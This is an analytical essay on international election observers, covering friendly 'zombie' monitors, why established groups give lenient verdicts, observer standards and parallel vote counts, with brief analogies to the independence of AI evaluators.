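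Adding a friendly observer would not help a government if audiences followed Kelley's rule, but it can help when they do not, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an audience thinks a government has a 50% chance of being honest. It also believes that observers condemn 50% of dishonest governments and, through error or bias, 10% of honest ones. After one group condemns the election, the audience's estimate that the government is honest falls to 17%. If a second group then approves the election, and the audience thinks this group is as reliable as the first and reached its view independently, the estimate rises to 26%. If the audience knows that the second group approves every election, the estimate stays at 17%.

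The friendly verdict has made condemnation less certain, though it has not persuaded anyone that the election was clean. A government can get a similar effect by attacking the critic. If it convinces the audience that the critic wrongly condemns one honest government in five, the audience will still see a 29% chance that the government is honest after the original condemnation, even without a friendly observer.

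### Whether friendly verdicts persuade voters

Many voters cannot tell a careful observer from a careless one. Low-quality groups often have official-sounding names and bring retired politicians with them. Some also gain trust because of who they are, regardless of their methods. Sarah Sunn Bush and colleagues discuss a survey experiment that she and Lauren Prather ran in Tunisia on how the identity of observers affects trust in an election. Observers from the Arab League, whose members were mostly authoritarian, raised Tunisians' confidence in the election more than higher-quality observers from the EU and the United States did. Tunisians considered the Arab League relatively capable and unbiased.

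Governments make use of this preference. When Western groups criticised Zimbabwe's 2013 election and SADC supported it, President Mugabe said, "we abide by the judgment of Africa".

Morrison and colleagues tested the effect of split verdicts on 583 people in Turkey in December 2022. Each read about an imaginary presidential election, won by one percentage point, that the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States had observed. In one version, both groups condemned the election. In the other, one condemned it and the other approved it, and the researchers chose at random which group approved. People who read about a split were more likely to think the election free and fair, and less likely to support protests.

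The experiment has limited relevance to shopping. Compared with the unanimous version, the split version had one more approval and one fewer condemnation, and either change could have produced the result. A government that shops can usually only add a friendly group, not remove a critical one. In about half of the split versions, the approving group was the OSCE, which nobody considers a zombie. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, and only 14% of them supported the governing party.

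In a newer experiment, described in the draft paper *Blaming the Refs*, Özkaraca and Pratt (2026) asked roughly 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. Some read that the African Union or the European Union had found the election neither free nor fair. Some of that group also read one of two government replies. In one, the president called the observers biased and told them to respect Kenya's sovereignty. In the other, the government cited approval from the East African Community, one of the groups on the low-quality list.

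The critical report lowered people's rating of the election by about two points on a ten-point scale, from an average of 5.1, among supporters of both main political coalitions. Neither reply reversed this drop overall. After a reply, strong supporters of the imagined president became more confident in the election and opponents became less confident, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The attack on the observers seemed to backfire, making people slightly more willing to protest.

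Kenyans may be unusually hard to persuade, because their Supreme Court annulled a presidential election in 2017 and they are used to disputed elections. Even so, the Kenyan experiment is better evidence than the Turkish one about the effect of adding a friendly observer. It suggests that the added verdict reassures government supporters and does little for anyone else.

### Protests after a split verdict

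Morrison and colleagues found a different pattern in actual elections. They examined 328 observed elections between 1990 and 2012 in countries that were not liberal democracies, and counted protests, clashes and similar events in the month after each vote. For an otherwise average election with two observer groups, their model predicts about 12 such events when both groups condemn the election and about two when one condemns it and the other approves. The difference remained when they controlled for the quality of the election, earlier unrest, press censorship and repression.

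That effect is very large, but it rests on few cases. Observer groups clearly split in only 9% of the elections that several groups observed, so the sample can't contain more than about 30 splits. A government with powerful allies abroad may also be both more likely to receive a favorable verdict and better able to discourage protest in ways that the controls miss.

Daxecker and Schneider had looked for a similar pattern and found much weaker evidence of it. After fraudulent elections, protest was significantly more likely when two or more strict groups had observed. It was not significantly more likely when strict and friendly groups had both observed, which they took as a sign that mixtures protect governments. But their estimate for a mixture was almost the same as for one strict group alone, so adding a friendly group made no visible difference. The studies may disagree partly because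 they measured different things. Morrison and colleagues recorded what the groups said and the news carried, while Daxecker and Schneider recorded which kinds of group attended. Daxecker and Schneider's mixtures could therefore include elections where the verdict was not split, because the friendly group's praise went unreported or the group joined in the criticism.

### Foreign officials and attacks on critics

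Foreign governments ought to be harder to fool than voters, since they employ specialists and can look up a group's record. Özkaraca and Pratt tested this with 205 current and former American officials, mostly from the Defense and State Departments, recruited through LinkedIn. The officials joined a simulated National Security Council meeting about the same imaginary Kenyan election. They heard an intelligence briefing, rated the election and recommended what to do about American aid.

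A critical report from observers cut the officials' confidence in the election by about 25 points out of 100. An attack on the observers by the Kenyan president restored 8 of those points, and citing the East African Community's approval had an effect of similar size. Neither of these two effects was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.06 and 0.09). Only about 2% of the people contacted responded, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but the officials unexpectedly seemed easier to sway than the Kenyan public.

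Officials who heard the president attack the observers became less willing to continue aid, even though their confidence in the election had risen. The friendly report did not have this effect, but it made officials more likely to mention uncertainty when they explained their decisions. A government that depends on aid may therefore be safer citing a friendly report than attacking critical observers.

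Governments still often attack observers and their findings. Russia's government called the criticism of its 2007 election "biased, groundless and unbalanced". After Venezuela's local elections in 2021, President Maduro called the EU's observers a "delegation of spies". Remarks like these may be meant mainly for supporters at home, who were the most receptive to them in the Kenyan experiment.

### What makes monitor shopping pay

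A government can shop for observers only if it has several groups to choose from. Governments in Africa and the former Soviet Union have had that choice for decades, while those in the Americas had almost none before 2004. Strict groups can't limit the supply of observers by staying away. The OSCE declined to observe in Russia in 2008 because the government was obstructing its work. Kelley approves of such refusals but warns that observers friendly to the government are likely to fill the gap, as they later did in Cambodia.

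Inviting lenient observers also works only if the audience cannot or will not rank the groups by credibility. If everyone had known that the CIS approves almost any election, its praise for Kazakhstan would have convinced no one. Researchers can look up how often a group has criticised fraudulent elections, but few voters will, and the American officials' reactions suggest that busy professionals may not either.

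Finally, inviting another observer group has to do little harm to a government's reputation. Researchers have found little sign that anyone punishes governments for it, and governments can present the extra invitation as openness or regional solidarity. In theory the invitation should hurt their reputation, because an honest government has less need of a friendly second opinion. Donors could treat an invitation to a group with a record of approving fraudulent elections as a warning, but they would first have to distinguish governments that were shopping for a lenient observer from those, like South Africa's, that were hosting observers from neighbouring countries.

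## Why established observer groups give lenient verdicts

Only some of the praise for flawed elections comes from friendly observers. Groups with experienced staff and long missions also approve elections that their own reports describe as badly run. Much of the evidence comes from Kelley's study of elections from 1975 to 2004, for which her team coded more than 40,000 pages of documents from over 600 missions.

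Observer groups' documents were hard to get. *International Election Monitoring* (Kemp, 2012) reports that when Kelley asked the OSCE for its reports on post-communist elections in the early 1990s, she was the first person to request them. She exchanged nearly 200 emails with the EU over records she had a right to see as a European citizen. A staff member at another organisation told her by phone that they were holding the report she wanted but had orders to say it did not exist.

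### Comparing a report's findings with its verdict

A final report has a long body that lists problems, and a summary that passes judgement. Kelley's team noticed that the summaries were often kinder than the body seemed to justify, and that later reports were often harsher than the statements issued just after the vote. Governments and journalists mostly pay attention to the summaries and early statements. The team therefore recorded the verdict separately from the findings, as Kelley and Kolev (2010), in *Election quality and international observation 1975-2004*, explain:

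1. Coders first read only the press statements, the introduction and the conclusion. From these they recorded whether the group called the election acceptable, unacceptable or something in between.
2. They then read the body and scored the problems in it from 0 to 3, under the headings of legal flaws, cheating, administrative failures and violence. All but the legal flaws got separate scores for election day and for the period before it.

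*D-Minus Elections* (Kelley, 2009), which covers 591 missions, found that observers' endorsements were associated with the interests of member states and donors, with fear of violence and with the wish to encourage democracy, even after accounting for the type and severity of the irregularities. For example, a group might accept an election in a country that matters to its members or donors, but condemn an election elsewhere with the same amount of recorded intimidation and ballot-box stuffing. One such pair would prove little, but the same pattern across hundreds of missions would mean that something besides the recorded problems was affecting the verdicts.

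This method judges a group by its own evidence, so nobody has to know how clean the election really was. The group also can't say it missed a problem that it wrote down. The method can still miss some leniency, because a timid group may soften the body of the report as well as the summary, or avoid looking for trouble, and then the two will match. Groups may also disagree in good faith about how much a given problem matters.

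At more than half of the observed elections, the strictest group present recorded at least moderate problems, a level at which reports used words like "fraud" and "marred". But the strictest group called the election unacceptable in only a little over a fifth of cases. This gap suggests that observers have considerable room for judgement. Some of the gap is legitimate, since a flawed election can still reflect what voters wanted.

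### Member states and the elections in Chad and Benin

Intergovernmental observer groups answer to governments, some of which hold elections no better than the ones their observers judge. Kelley found that regional organisations with more undemocratic members were the least neutral. Such members have a reason to go easy on one another, because criticising a neighbour's election can raise questions about their own. Small non-governmental groups criticised more freely but had less money and less influence over the host government.

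The presidential elections in Benin and Chad on 11 April 2021, which both incumbents were certain to win, show how this works. *Not Free or Credible* (Cottiero 2021) describes how President Patrice Talon of Benin had kept most of his opponents off the ballot with new eligibility rules and had prosecuted prominent critics on false charges. President Idriss Déby of Chad had also disqualified rivals, and his security forces had injured dozens of peaceful protesters and arrested at least 112 opposition members and activists.

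The African Union observed both elections, alongside the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Benin and its central African counterpart in Chad. Both presidents had violated the African Union's own charter on democracy, but none of the missions condemned either of them. The ECOWAS observers described the voting in Benin as "orderly, transparent and professional". The African Union and the central African organisation said at a joint press conference that Chad's election had been peaceful and calm.

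Cottiero attributes the lenient verdicts to the way these organisations work. Heads of state make the important decisions, senior officials know they can easily lose their jobs, and members may stop paying their dues if the organisation criticises them. The heads of state also want stability for leaders like themselves. Déby was a leading ally against the armed group Boko Haram, and Talon's methods resembled those of the leaders of Togo and Guinea. ECOWAS did act against a president in 2017, when its leaders forced out Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia after he tried and failed to rig his own election. But Jammeh had become an embarrassment to the region, so his case also fits Cottiero's explanation.

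### Manipulation before election day

The observers in Benin may have described the voting accurately, because Talon had done the damage months earlier. Kelley found that doing the damage early helps governments in general. According to the ACE Project's summary of her results, observer groups were much more likely to condemn an election for open fraud around election day than for administrative problems or earlier manipulation.

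One reason is that quiet manipulation is easier to excuse. Kelley and Kolev separated cheating from administrative failure by asking whether the act implied intent. Vote buying is deliberate, but names could be missing from a voter list because of a plot or bad record-keeping. An observer who wants to avoid a quarrel can choose the innocent explanation, and often nobody can prove it wrong.

Kelley calls this a bias, but the ACE Project cautions that it is hard to distinguish from a deliberate decision to give election day more weight. A group might believe that stuffing ballot boxes is worse than slanting the television news. Either way, the finding gives statistical support to what Carothers noticed in the 1990s about verdicts that rest on polling day.

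### Donors and strategic allies

Western governments pay for much of the world's election observation, and they also have aid and security interests in the countries that hold the elections. A finding of fraud can force a donor to suspend an aid programme it would rather keep. *Double standards* (Dodsworth, 2018) cites accounts of Western aid officials who pressed observers to tone down their reports for this reason. Critics also attribute observers' lenient treatment of Uganda to the country's large role in the African Union's military mission in Somalia.

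Dodsworth tested these suspicions on 633 elections that Western groups observed between 1991 and 2012, comparing whether the observers alleged significant fraud with how country experts rated each election. When the experts gave an election a poor rating of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, Western observers had a 21% probability of alleging fraud if it was in sub-Saharan Africa and a 47% probability if it was elsewhere. Aid, strategic importance, progress and the risk of violence did not fully account for the difference.

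The results on aid are contradictory. Kelley found more lenient verdicts for countries that received more aid, but this was one of her less robust findings. Dodsworth found the opposite for 2002 to 2012, when the probability of a fraud allegation was about 18% in a country with $100 million in aid and about 28% in one with $800 million. By then, donors may have been under more pressure to insist on clean elections. American military aid seemed to discourage allegations, but that result depended on three elections, in Rwanda in 2003, Armenia in 2008 and Egypt in 2012. Given the aid officials' interventions, donors probably do soften some verdicts, but the statistics don't show a consistent effect.

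A funder can also want good news about its own work. In 1996 the OSCE both supervised and judged Bosnia's first postwar elections. Kelley uses the case to show that sponsors who have spent heavily on an election expect to hear that the money achieved something. This conflict of interest did not depend on pressure from Bosnia's government.

### Fear of violence and credit for progress

An accusation of fraud can lead the losing side to protest or provoke a government crackdown, and observers know that people may die. Kelley found that fear of such violence was associated with milder verdicts. Dodsworth measured the risk by whether riots or protests over alleged fraud had followed the country's previous election. Among elections of the same quality from 2002 to 2012, such a history lowered the probability of a fraud allegation by about 13 percentage points. It had no clear effect in the 1990s.

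Observers also reward improvement. Most of them want to promote democracy as well as report on it, so they may praise a bad election that was better than the last one to encourage the government to keep improving. They used the phrase "a step in the right direction" so often in their statements that critics mocked it. Dodsworth found that, for current elections of the same quality, observers were roughly half as likely to allege fraud when the experts' rating had risen by 0.1 since the previous election as when it had fallen by 0.1.

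Encouragement of this kind is defensible if the report keeps it separate from the verdict. Whether the government won fairly is a different question from whether the country is improving. Observers who combine the two give readers a more favourable impression of the election than the evidence supports.

### The OSCE under pressure from Russia

Governments under observation can also push back directly. In 2004 the presidents of nine former Soviet states, including Russia, accused the OSCE's election office (ODIHR) of applying double standards. Their campaign became known as the Astana Appeal. *Bias in the eye of beholder* (Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve, 2022) tested the accusation on 303 OSCE final reports published between 1995 and 2020.

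They chose ten reports on good elections and ten on bad ones as reference points. A computer program then scored all the reports by comparing their vocabulary with one reference report of each kind, and the team combined the results from all 100 possible pairs. Experts' ratings of the same elections explained about 64% of the variation in the scores. If a report was more favourable than the rating predicted, they treated the difference as possible leniency.

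Overall, the OSCE did well. Its reports matched the experts' judgments more closely over time, and the estimates imply that the typical discrepancy roughly halved between 1995 and 2020.

Mochtak and colleagues tested whether the OSCE was harsher on Russia and its allies, as those governments claimed. None of their analyses showed this. In the simplest comparison, the OSCE treated these countries the same as others. After the team adjusted for differences such as national wealth, the type of election and the size of the mission, the reports on Russia and its allies were more favourable than the experts' ratings warranted, by a moderate 0.4 or so of a standard deviation. Because this difference depends on the adjustments, the study is better evidence against Russia's complaint than for leniency towards Russia.

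Mochtak and colleagues think the OSCE moderated its criticism to appease the Russian-led group and fend off the structural changes it demanded. They concede that governments may also have learned to cheat in ways observers could not document. If they are right about the pressure, attacking observers can soften their criticism even when the attacks convince nobody. Özkaraca and Pratt found that an attack on critical observers did not restore Kenyans' overall confidence in an imaginary election, but their experiment could not measure how years of such attacks affect observers.

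The study also covers a gap in Kelley's method by scoring the wording of whole reports, so it could pick up caution in the body as well as in the summary. It found milder reports on countries that were richer, had more income from natural resources or received more aid. The aid result agrees with Kelley's and contradicts Dodsworth's, although the OSCE works in a different region from the one that most concerned Dodsworth.

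### Azerbaijan's presidential election in 2013

In all these cases the pressure on observers was political, and in Azerbaijan money was involved as well. President Ilham Aliyev won a third term in October 2013 with about 85% of the vote. ODIHR reported limits on free speech and assembly, and allegations that candidates and voters had been intimidated. Its observers rated the count as bad or very bad at 58% of the polling stations where they watched it.

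Delegations from the European Parliament and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had watched the same election. The Assembly is made up of legislators from the Council's member countries, so both delegations were groups of visiting politicians. In a joint statement, they called the process around election day "free, fair and transparent". Both bodies were well established, unlike the obscure groups that governments invite to dilute criticism. Kelley had classed the European Parliament as one of the stricter observers, based on its record up to 2004.

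The Assembly later appointed three former judges to investigate allegations that Azerbaijan had bought influence among its members. In April 2018 they reported that a group of members had worked in Azerbaijan's favour, and that they strongly suspected several current and former members of corruption. The former leader of the Assembly's centre-right group had received more than €2 million from Azerbaijani sources. The investigators also examined the Assembly's January 2013 vote to reject a critical report on Azerbaijan's political prisoners. The Assembly afterwards barred more than a dozen former members from its premises for life.

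This is capture in its most direct form, because the government had cultivated and paid people inside the institution that was supposed to scrutinise it. Not everyone who praised the election had necessarily taken a bribe. Some of the legislators may have visited a few orderly polling stations and reported what they saw. But ODIHR's criticism was available to them, and their statement gave Aliyev's government a favourable verdict with two respected names on it.

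### Whether mild verdicts do any good

Observers may soften a verdict because they believe a mild one will let them stay in the country, prevent bloodshed or help reformers, rather than out of weakness or dishonesty.

Access does matter for observers. Kelley lists the Philippines in 1986, Panama in 1989, Peru in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004 as countries whose governments looked unpromising but where observers were present when an opportunity for change arose. In Peru and Ukraine, though, they contributed by criticising the election. Criticism also probably does not usually keep observers out of later elections. Western groups attended every election in Dodsworth's data, and about 18% of these elections followed one at which Western observers had alleged fraud. They alleged fraud at 22% of elections overall, so the 18% figure should be much lower if an allegation normally kept them out of the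 next election. A government might still have replaced one Western group with a more lenient one, which these figures would not show.

The argument about bloodshed has more support. Morrison and colleagues found far more protests and clashes after elections that two groups condemned than after those on which the groups disagreed. But an honest verdict can also calm people down. Marinov and Hyde (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that reputable observers help citizens act together against real fraud and also discredit "sore loser" protests, in which a party that lost fairly claims to have been cheated. An observer known for approving everything cannot discredit such protests, because its approval gives the losing side no evidence that the vote was fair.

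Observers can also reduce the danger without changing their findings. The ACE Project suggests that a group may delay a statement that is likely to incite violence until people are calmer. For violent settings, Kelley recommends quieter missions that give practical help and don't pronounce on the election's validity. Both options avoid telling the public that a stolen election was fair. In Chad, a mild verdict did not bring stability. Rebels crossed the border on election day, and nine days later the army announced that the rebels had killed Déby. Criticism from observers might not have changed any of this, but the case gives little support for softening a verdict to keep the peace.

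To study reform, Kelley compared elections that had different kinds of observers. She counted a group as high-quality if it had criticised at least half of the highly problematic elections it attended. The comparison leaves out single-party states, countries already rated as free, first multiparty elections, and elections held after a war or coup.

| Observers present | Power changed hands | Election was acceptable |
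|---|---|---|
| High-quality groups | 35% | 61% |
| Low-quality groups | 15% | 49% |
| None | 12% | 48% |

Elections with lenient observers were barely better than those with none, whereas one would expect a larger difference if leniency helped countries to reform gradually. The comparison is not conclusive, because governments that admit strict observers may already be more willing to hold a clean election, and lenient groups may work in places where clean elections are harder to hold. Still, there is good reason to expect strictness to help, because politicians have little to fear from observers who will not criticise them, and a government that is praised for each small improvement can win approval without making a large one.

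Kelley also found that observation works best where citizens already want change and foreign governments are willing to use their influence. In those countries, an honest report gives both something to act on. The case for mildness therefore supports tact, delay and sometimes silence, but gives little support to a verdict that contradicts the findings.

### Why separate funding is not enough

Host governments did not pay the official costs of these missions. According to the ACE Project, member states fund the intergovernmental groups, while non-governmental groups must seek grants from outside donors for each election. This removes the most obvious motive for leniency, the wish to keep a paying client. But a funder may still need the host government's friendship, and overseers could be the next to face observers. And Azerbaijan still paid some individuals privately.

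Adding a more independent source of money does not necessarily help either. In 2015 the United States committed up to $298.7 million to ECOWAS over five years, partly to strengthen democratic institutions, but heads of state still controlled the organisation when it sent observers to Benin. Kelley considers whether regional organisations could pay non-governmental groups to observe in their place, but warns that groups that came to depend on this money could end up serving their funders' interests.

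AI evaluators that take no money from developers can also have reasons to be lenient. A government institute may answer to ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country. A nonprofit funded by donations may worry that a harsh report will end its access to the next model or damage a company whose approach to safety its donors admire. To judge an evaluator's independence, readers need to know who funds it, who can dismiss its leaders and what it would lose by publishing bad news. Kelley recommends that observers attach a conflict-of-interest statement to every report, and AI evaluators could do the same.

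## What reputation, common standards and open methods do for observer groups

An observer group that approves a stolen election risks its reputation, which should offset some of the political pressure to be lenient. But the risk matters only if people the group depends on discover the mistake and withhold something it needs, such as money, attention or invitations. Groups depend on very different people, so the same mistake can seriously harm one group without affecting another.

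### Who can punish a wrong verdict

The Carter Center and the National Democratic Institute (NDI) depend on donors and on the officials and journalists who use their findings. Merloe (2015) notes in *Election Monitoring vs. Disinformation* that American and European officials and major news outlets often cite credible observers when they comment on an election. A group that officials and journalists no longer trust has little to offer donors.

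Observers from the CIS, by contrast, depend on its member governments, so they could be harmed by criticising a bad election but not by praising it. Before Zimbabwe's 2013 election, President Mugabe warned that his country would leave SADC if the organisation "decides to do stupid things". Huge numbers of opposition supporters were then unable to register or vote, and SADC's observers still made positive statements. The mission's 80 observers from Botswana contradicted them in their own statement. Botswana is one of the region's more democratic countries, so its observers probably had less to fear from an honest report.

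Citizen observers can lose their freedom as well as their funding. After Azerbaijan's 2013 election, a court sentenced Anar Mammadli, the head of a credible local group, to five and a half years in prison on what Merloe calls trumped-up charges.

Wrong verdicts often come to light late or not at all. Other observers may publish contrary findings within days, but the audience has to decide whom to believe. A court has more authority but rarely intervenes. Özkaraca and Pratt point out that Kenya's Supreme Court was the first court in Africa to overturn a presidential election when it annulled the 2017 vote. Two parliamentary delegations praised Azerbaijan's 2013 election, and investigators reported on corruption in the Council of Europe's assembly only four and a half years later.

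Even a court ruling may not settle what the observers got wrong. An article in The Conversation says observers lost standing after courts annulled Kenya's 2017 and Malawi's 2019 elections, because many commentators had treated the observers' statements as endorsements. It calls this partly a misreading. Preliminary statements are long and full of qualifications, and the press tends to reduce them to "free and fair".

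A group can therefore lose respect over a verdict it did not clearly give. It can also use the ambiguity to protect itself, because if the body of a report lists the problems and the summary is mild, the group can later point to whichever part turned out to be right. This may be another reason for the gap Kelley found between observers' findings and their verdicts.

### What endorsers of the Declaration of Principles promise

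The established groups tried to protect their collective reputation by agreeing on standards. NDI and the United Nations began the work in 2001, and more than 20 organisations took part. Merloe was the lead drafter of the resulting *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005). According to NDI's *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation (DoP)*, the number of endorsers had grown from 21 to 54 by 2025.

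| Subject | What endorsers agree to | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nobody with a conflict of interest that would affect their judgement may join a mission | Each group vets its own people |
| Funding | Missions should not take money or infrastructure from the host government | A group need only be ready to name its other funders on reasonable request |
| Access | A mission should not go ahead unless the government guarantees free movement, open contacts and no limit on the mission's size | Each group decides whether a breach is serious enough to withdraw |
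| Publication | Missions issue a statement after the vote and a final report later | There is no fixed deadline or minimum content |
| Method | Missions are large and long enough to judge the whole process, and groups are open about their methods | There is no common method or minimum size |

Nobody enforces these promises. The United Nations records endorsements, but the ACE Project notes that new endorsers face no vetting or trial period and that no mechanism exists for checking their work afterwards. A group that departs from the Declaration is supposed to publicly explain why and answer other endorsers' questions. If an individual observer breaks the accompanying code of conduct, only the leaders of that observer's mission can act. Endorsers have held annual meetings on the standards since 2006, but fewer than half of the endorsers attend, according to Sunn Bush and colleagues.

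Endorsing the Declaration is also easy by design, because an organisation's political bodies do not have to approve the endorsement. A secretariat can therefore commit to standards that its member governments do not intend to let it meet. ECOWAS has endorsed the Declaration and says it writes detailed final reports, but its members usually do not let it release them.

### Whether endorsers behave better

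In the data that Sunn Bush and colleagues collected, 20 of the 34 endorsers (59%) usually published final reports of at least three pages, compared with 8 of the 107 other groups (7%). Endorsement is therefore a useful first filter, and Merloe recommends it to journalists as a starting point. But the length of a report doesn't indicate its honesty, and the comparison is rough because it gives a group that observed one election the same weight as the OSCE.

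The difference also does not show that endorsing the Declaration changed any group's behaviour. Groups that already published thorough reports had the least to lose by signing. All 12 groups that an earlier study had classed as high-quality endorsed it, and at least one of them, ODIHR, had published a handbook of its methods nine years before the Declaration.

To test whether endorsing the Declaration makes a difference, researchers would have to compare groups before and after they signed, and with similar groups that never did. Nobody seems to have done this. Kelley's data on verdicts stop in 2004, the year before the Declaration. ODIHR's reports moved closer to experts' ratings between 1995 and 2020, but this covers only one endorser and starts a decade before the Declaration. The African Union, which now sits on the committee that guides the endorsers, began publishing its final reports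 in 2012. Pressure from its peers may have contributed, but if so, it worked slowly.

Endorsement of NDI's *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* helps distinguish credible observer groups mainly because many of the groups that approve every election simply have not signed it. Its 2024 list of endorsers does not include the CIS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation or SADC, although a separate forum of parliaments from SADC countries has signed.

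*"Zombie" election monitors* (Szilagyi 2017) summarises an online discussion among practitioners in which Holly Ruthrauff, a former ODIHR adviser, proposed challenging the CIS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation over their methods and encouraging them to sign the common standards. This might improve their work. But without vetting, signing might also give them a credential they hadn't earned. It would then be a weaker sign of a group's quality, just as inviting observers became a weaker sign of a government's honesty once cheating governments did it too.

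### Published methods and long-term observers

ODIHR published its observation handbook in 1996, and the European Union followed in 2002. A published method makes a verdict harder to distort because it settles what observers will record before anyone knows the result. For example, anyone who wanted to soften ODIHR's criticism of the vote count in Azerbaijan in 2013 would have had to leave out the share of polling stations with a bad rating, a figure many colleagues had helped produce.

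Long-term observers gather evidence from the months before an election, and that evidence still counts if election day is orderly. According to Merloe, the two parliamentary delegations that praised Azerbaijan's election had looked only at election day, while ODIHR had also followed the earlier crackdown on critics. The delegations would normally have joined the OSCE in a single statement, but this time they issued their own. Merloe suspects that the Azerbaijani government had helped to fill the delegations with sympathisers.

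A published method still leaves the final judgement to the group's leaders. The Declaration has no formula for turning findings into a verdict, so a group with months of evidence can still write a mild summary. Its leaders can also speak too soon. In Zimbabwe in 2013, the head of the African Union delegation praised the election to the press before the mission released its more guarded statement, and the praise overshadowed the later criticism. The Declaration's code of conduct bars observers from commenting before their mission does, but a mission's leaders can make exceptions.

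### The margin of error in a parallel vote count

A parallel vote count leaves less room for interpretation because it estimates the national result with a margin of error that anyone can check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20,000 polling stations of equal size and that observers watch the count at 1,000 of them. Candidate A's share of the vote varies between stations, with a standard deviation (*s*) of 15 percentage points. With *n* as the number of stations in the sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

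margin = 1.96 × *s* / √*n* = 1.96 × 15 / √1,000 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

If A averages 48.5% in the sample, A's share of all the votes that polling stations counted is very likely between 47.6% and 49.4%. An official result of 52% would be strong evidence that someone changed the figures after the stations counted them. But if A averaged 49.8% in the sample and the official result was 50.4%, the observers could not tell who had won. With only 100 stations, the margin of error would grow to 2.9 points, which is too wide to identify the winner of most close elections.

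The number of stations matters much more than the number of ballots, because people who vote at the same station tend to vote alike. If 500 people voted at each station, the sample would include 500,000 ballots, and treating them as independent draws would give a margin of error of about 0.14 points, which is far too narrow.

The calculation also fails if the sample isn't random. Suppose officials keep observers out of 200 of the 1,000 stations, all in A's strongholds. If A won 70% of the vote there and 47% elsewhere, A's true share is 51.6%, but the observers would estimate 47%, with a margin of error of about one point. They would wrongly conclude that A had lost. In Venezuela, Merloe reports, the authorities capped the number of citizen observers and divided credentials between "pro-Chavista" and "pro-opposition" groups, which made it extremely difficult for credible observers to cover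 a representative sample.

A parallel count can detect only tampering that happens after polling stations have counted their ballots. False votes from a stuffed ballot box are already in the station's total, and voters whom officials turned away do not appear in it. Even a perfect parallel count would have missed the main abuse in Zimbabwe's 2013 election. A coalition of citizen groups with 7,099 observers still criticised the election severely, because it had also studied the process over a long period.

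### ODIHR's refusals to observe in Russia

A group can also protect its reputation by not observing an election. In 2007 Russia's invitation to observe its parliamentary election arrived late and came with what ODIHR called unprecedented restrictions. ODIHR planned to send 20 experts on 7 November and 50 more people on 15 November, but it cancelled the mission after repeated attempts to get visas failed. It also refused to observe the presidential election in 2008.

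The 2021 dispute was over how many observers Russia would admit for its parliamentary election. ODIHR wanted 80 long-term and 420 short-term observers, according to Fake Observers' *Individual observers at the 2021 Russian parliamentary election*. The Russian authorities cited the pandemic and limited ODIHR to 50 people and the OSCE's parliamentary assembly to 10, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Russian elections again without OSCE observation* (2021). The OSCE replied that no pandemic rule seemed to prevent a full mission, The Moscow Times reported in *OSCE Says Will Not Monitor Russian Parliamentary Elections* (2021). Both bodies called off their missions on 4 August. ODIHR's director, Matteo Mecacci, explained that observers must be able to decide for themselves how many people they need (ODIHR, 2021), which is also one of the Declaration's conditions.

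A Russian lawmaker claimed instead, according to the state news agency TASS, that ODIHR stays away when it expects to find nothing worth announcing. This is hard to believe because ODIHR had set out its plans in June, before Russia imposed the limit, so outsiders could see that it had not invented its requirements as an excuse. An AI evaluator could similarly publish the minimum access it needs before it negotiates with a developer.

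The refusal did little harm to ODIHR's standing with the governments that support it. The United States endorsed it the next day in the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *Protecting the Integrity of OSCE’s Election Observation Methodology* (2021). Russia could not claim that ODIHR had observed the election. But the public lost the evidence that even a small mission might have gathered, and Russia still had other observers. The head of its election commission said that other international groups would get the vacant places, according to TASS's *CEC chair regrets ODIHR’s decision not to send observers to Duma election*.

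A group that refuses to observe an election does not necessarily lose access to later ones. ODIHR refused to observe Russia's elections in 2007 and 2008, and later observed there again. It refused again in 2021, and this time the absence has lasted longer. Russia did not invite OSCE observers to its presidential election in 2024 or its parliamentary election in 2026, and ODIHR counts the 2026 election as the third nationwide vote in a row that the OSCE has been unable to observe. Russia's break with the West over Ukraine is a more likely reason than the 2021 refusal. A threat to stay away works only while the government still wants the observers' approval, and by 2024 Russia had little Western approval left to lose.

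### What voters know about observer groups

Most voters know too little to reward a careful group or punish a careless one. Researchers interviewed 520 people in Zambia, The Gambia and Kenya for the study behind the article in The Conversation. Few could name an observer mission, and many confused observers with polling staff or party agents. Of 120 Kenyans asked about observers' past performance, only one mentioned the controversy over the 2017 election. Yet support for observation was strong in all three countries. Zambians and Kenyans preferred foreign observers to local ones, whom they often thought biased or corruptible, while Gambians tended to prefer local observers.

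These were in-depth interviews, so the exact proportions may not hold for each country as a whole. By contrast, *Election Observation as an Exercise in African Agency*, on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, reports that Kenyans called observers "neo-colonial" after the court annulled the 2017 election. Both accounts could be accurate if the anger was limited to people who follow politics closely, or had faded by 2022, when the Kenyan interviews took place.

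Experiments suggest that voters react to observers, but not according to the observers' records. Özkaraca and Pratt found that criticism from the African Union lowered Kenyans' confidence in a hypothetical election about as much as criticism from the European Union did. Tunisians, as the earlier survey found, responded best to the Arab League. A stricter record would therefore have helped the European observers little with either audience.

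The general label "international observer" still carries weight. RNW Media's *When the Fakes Borrow the Trust* reports that forgers at Zambia's 2026 election circulated posts with fake UN emblems, which claimed that international observers had congratulated a candidate before there were any results. The forgers presumably expected voters to trust the label without asking which observers had spoken.

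When voters don't distinguish between observer groups, a strict group shares the blame for other groups' mistakes and gets little credit for its own accuracy, while a lenient group benefits from trust that others have earned. Reputation among voters is therefore a weak check on any one group, and most of the discipline has to come from officials, donors and journalists who can tell the groups apart.

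### ODIHR and the two parliamentary delegations

Azerbaijan's 2013 election shows that concern for reputation disciplines some observer groups more than others. ODIHR employs election specialists, and its readers in foreign ministries compare its reports with other sources. Calling the election fair would have damaged the work it is best known for.

The visiting legislators who called Azerbaijan's election fair had less to lose. Observing elections was a small part of their jobs, and few of their voters were likely to care what they had said about it. The Council of Europe's assembly later punished some members for corruption, but legislators who had only been careless had little to fear. The Declaration has no procedure for removing endorsers, and its 2024 list included both the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's assembly.

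## What happens when the assessed party chooses and pays

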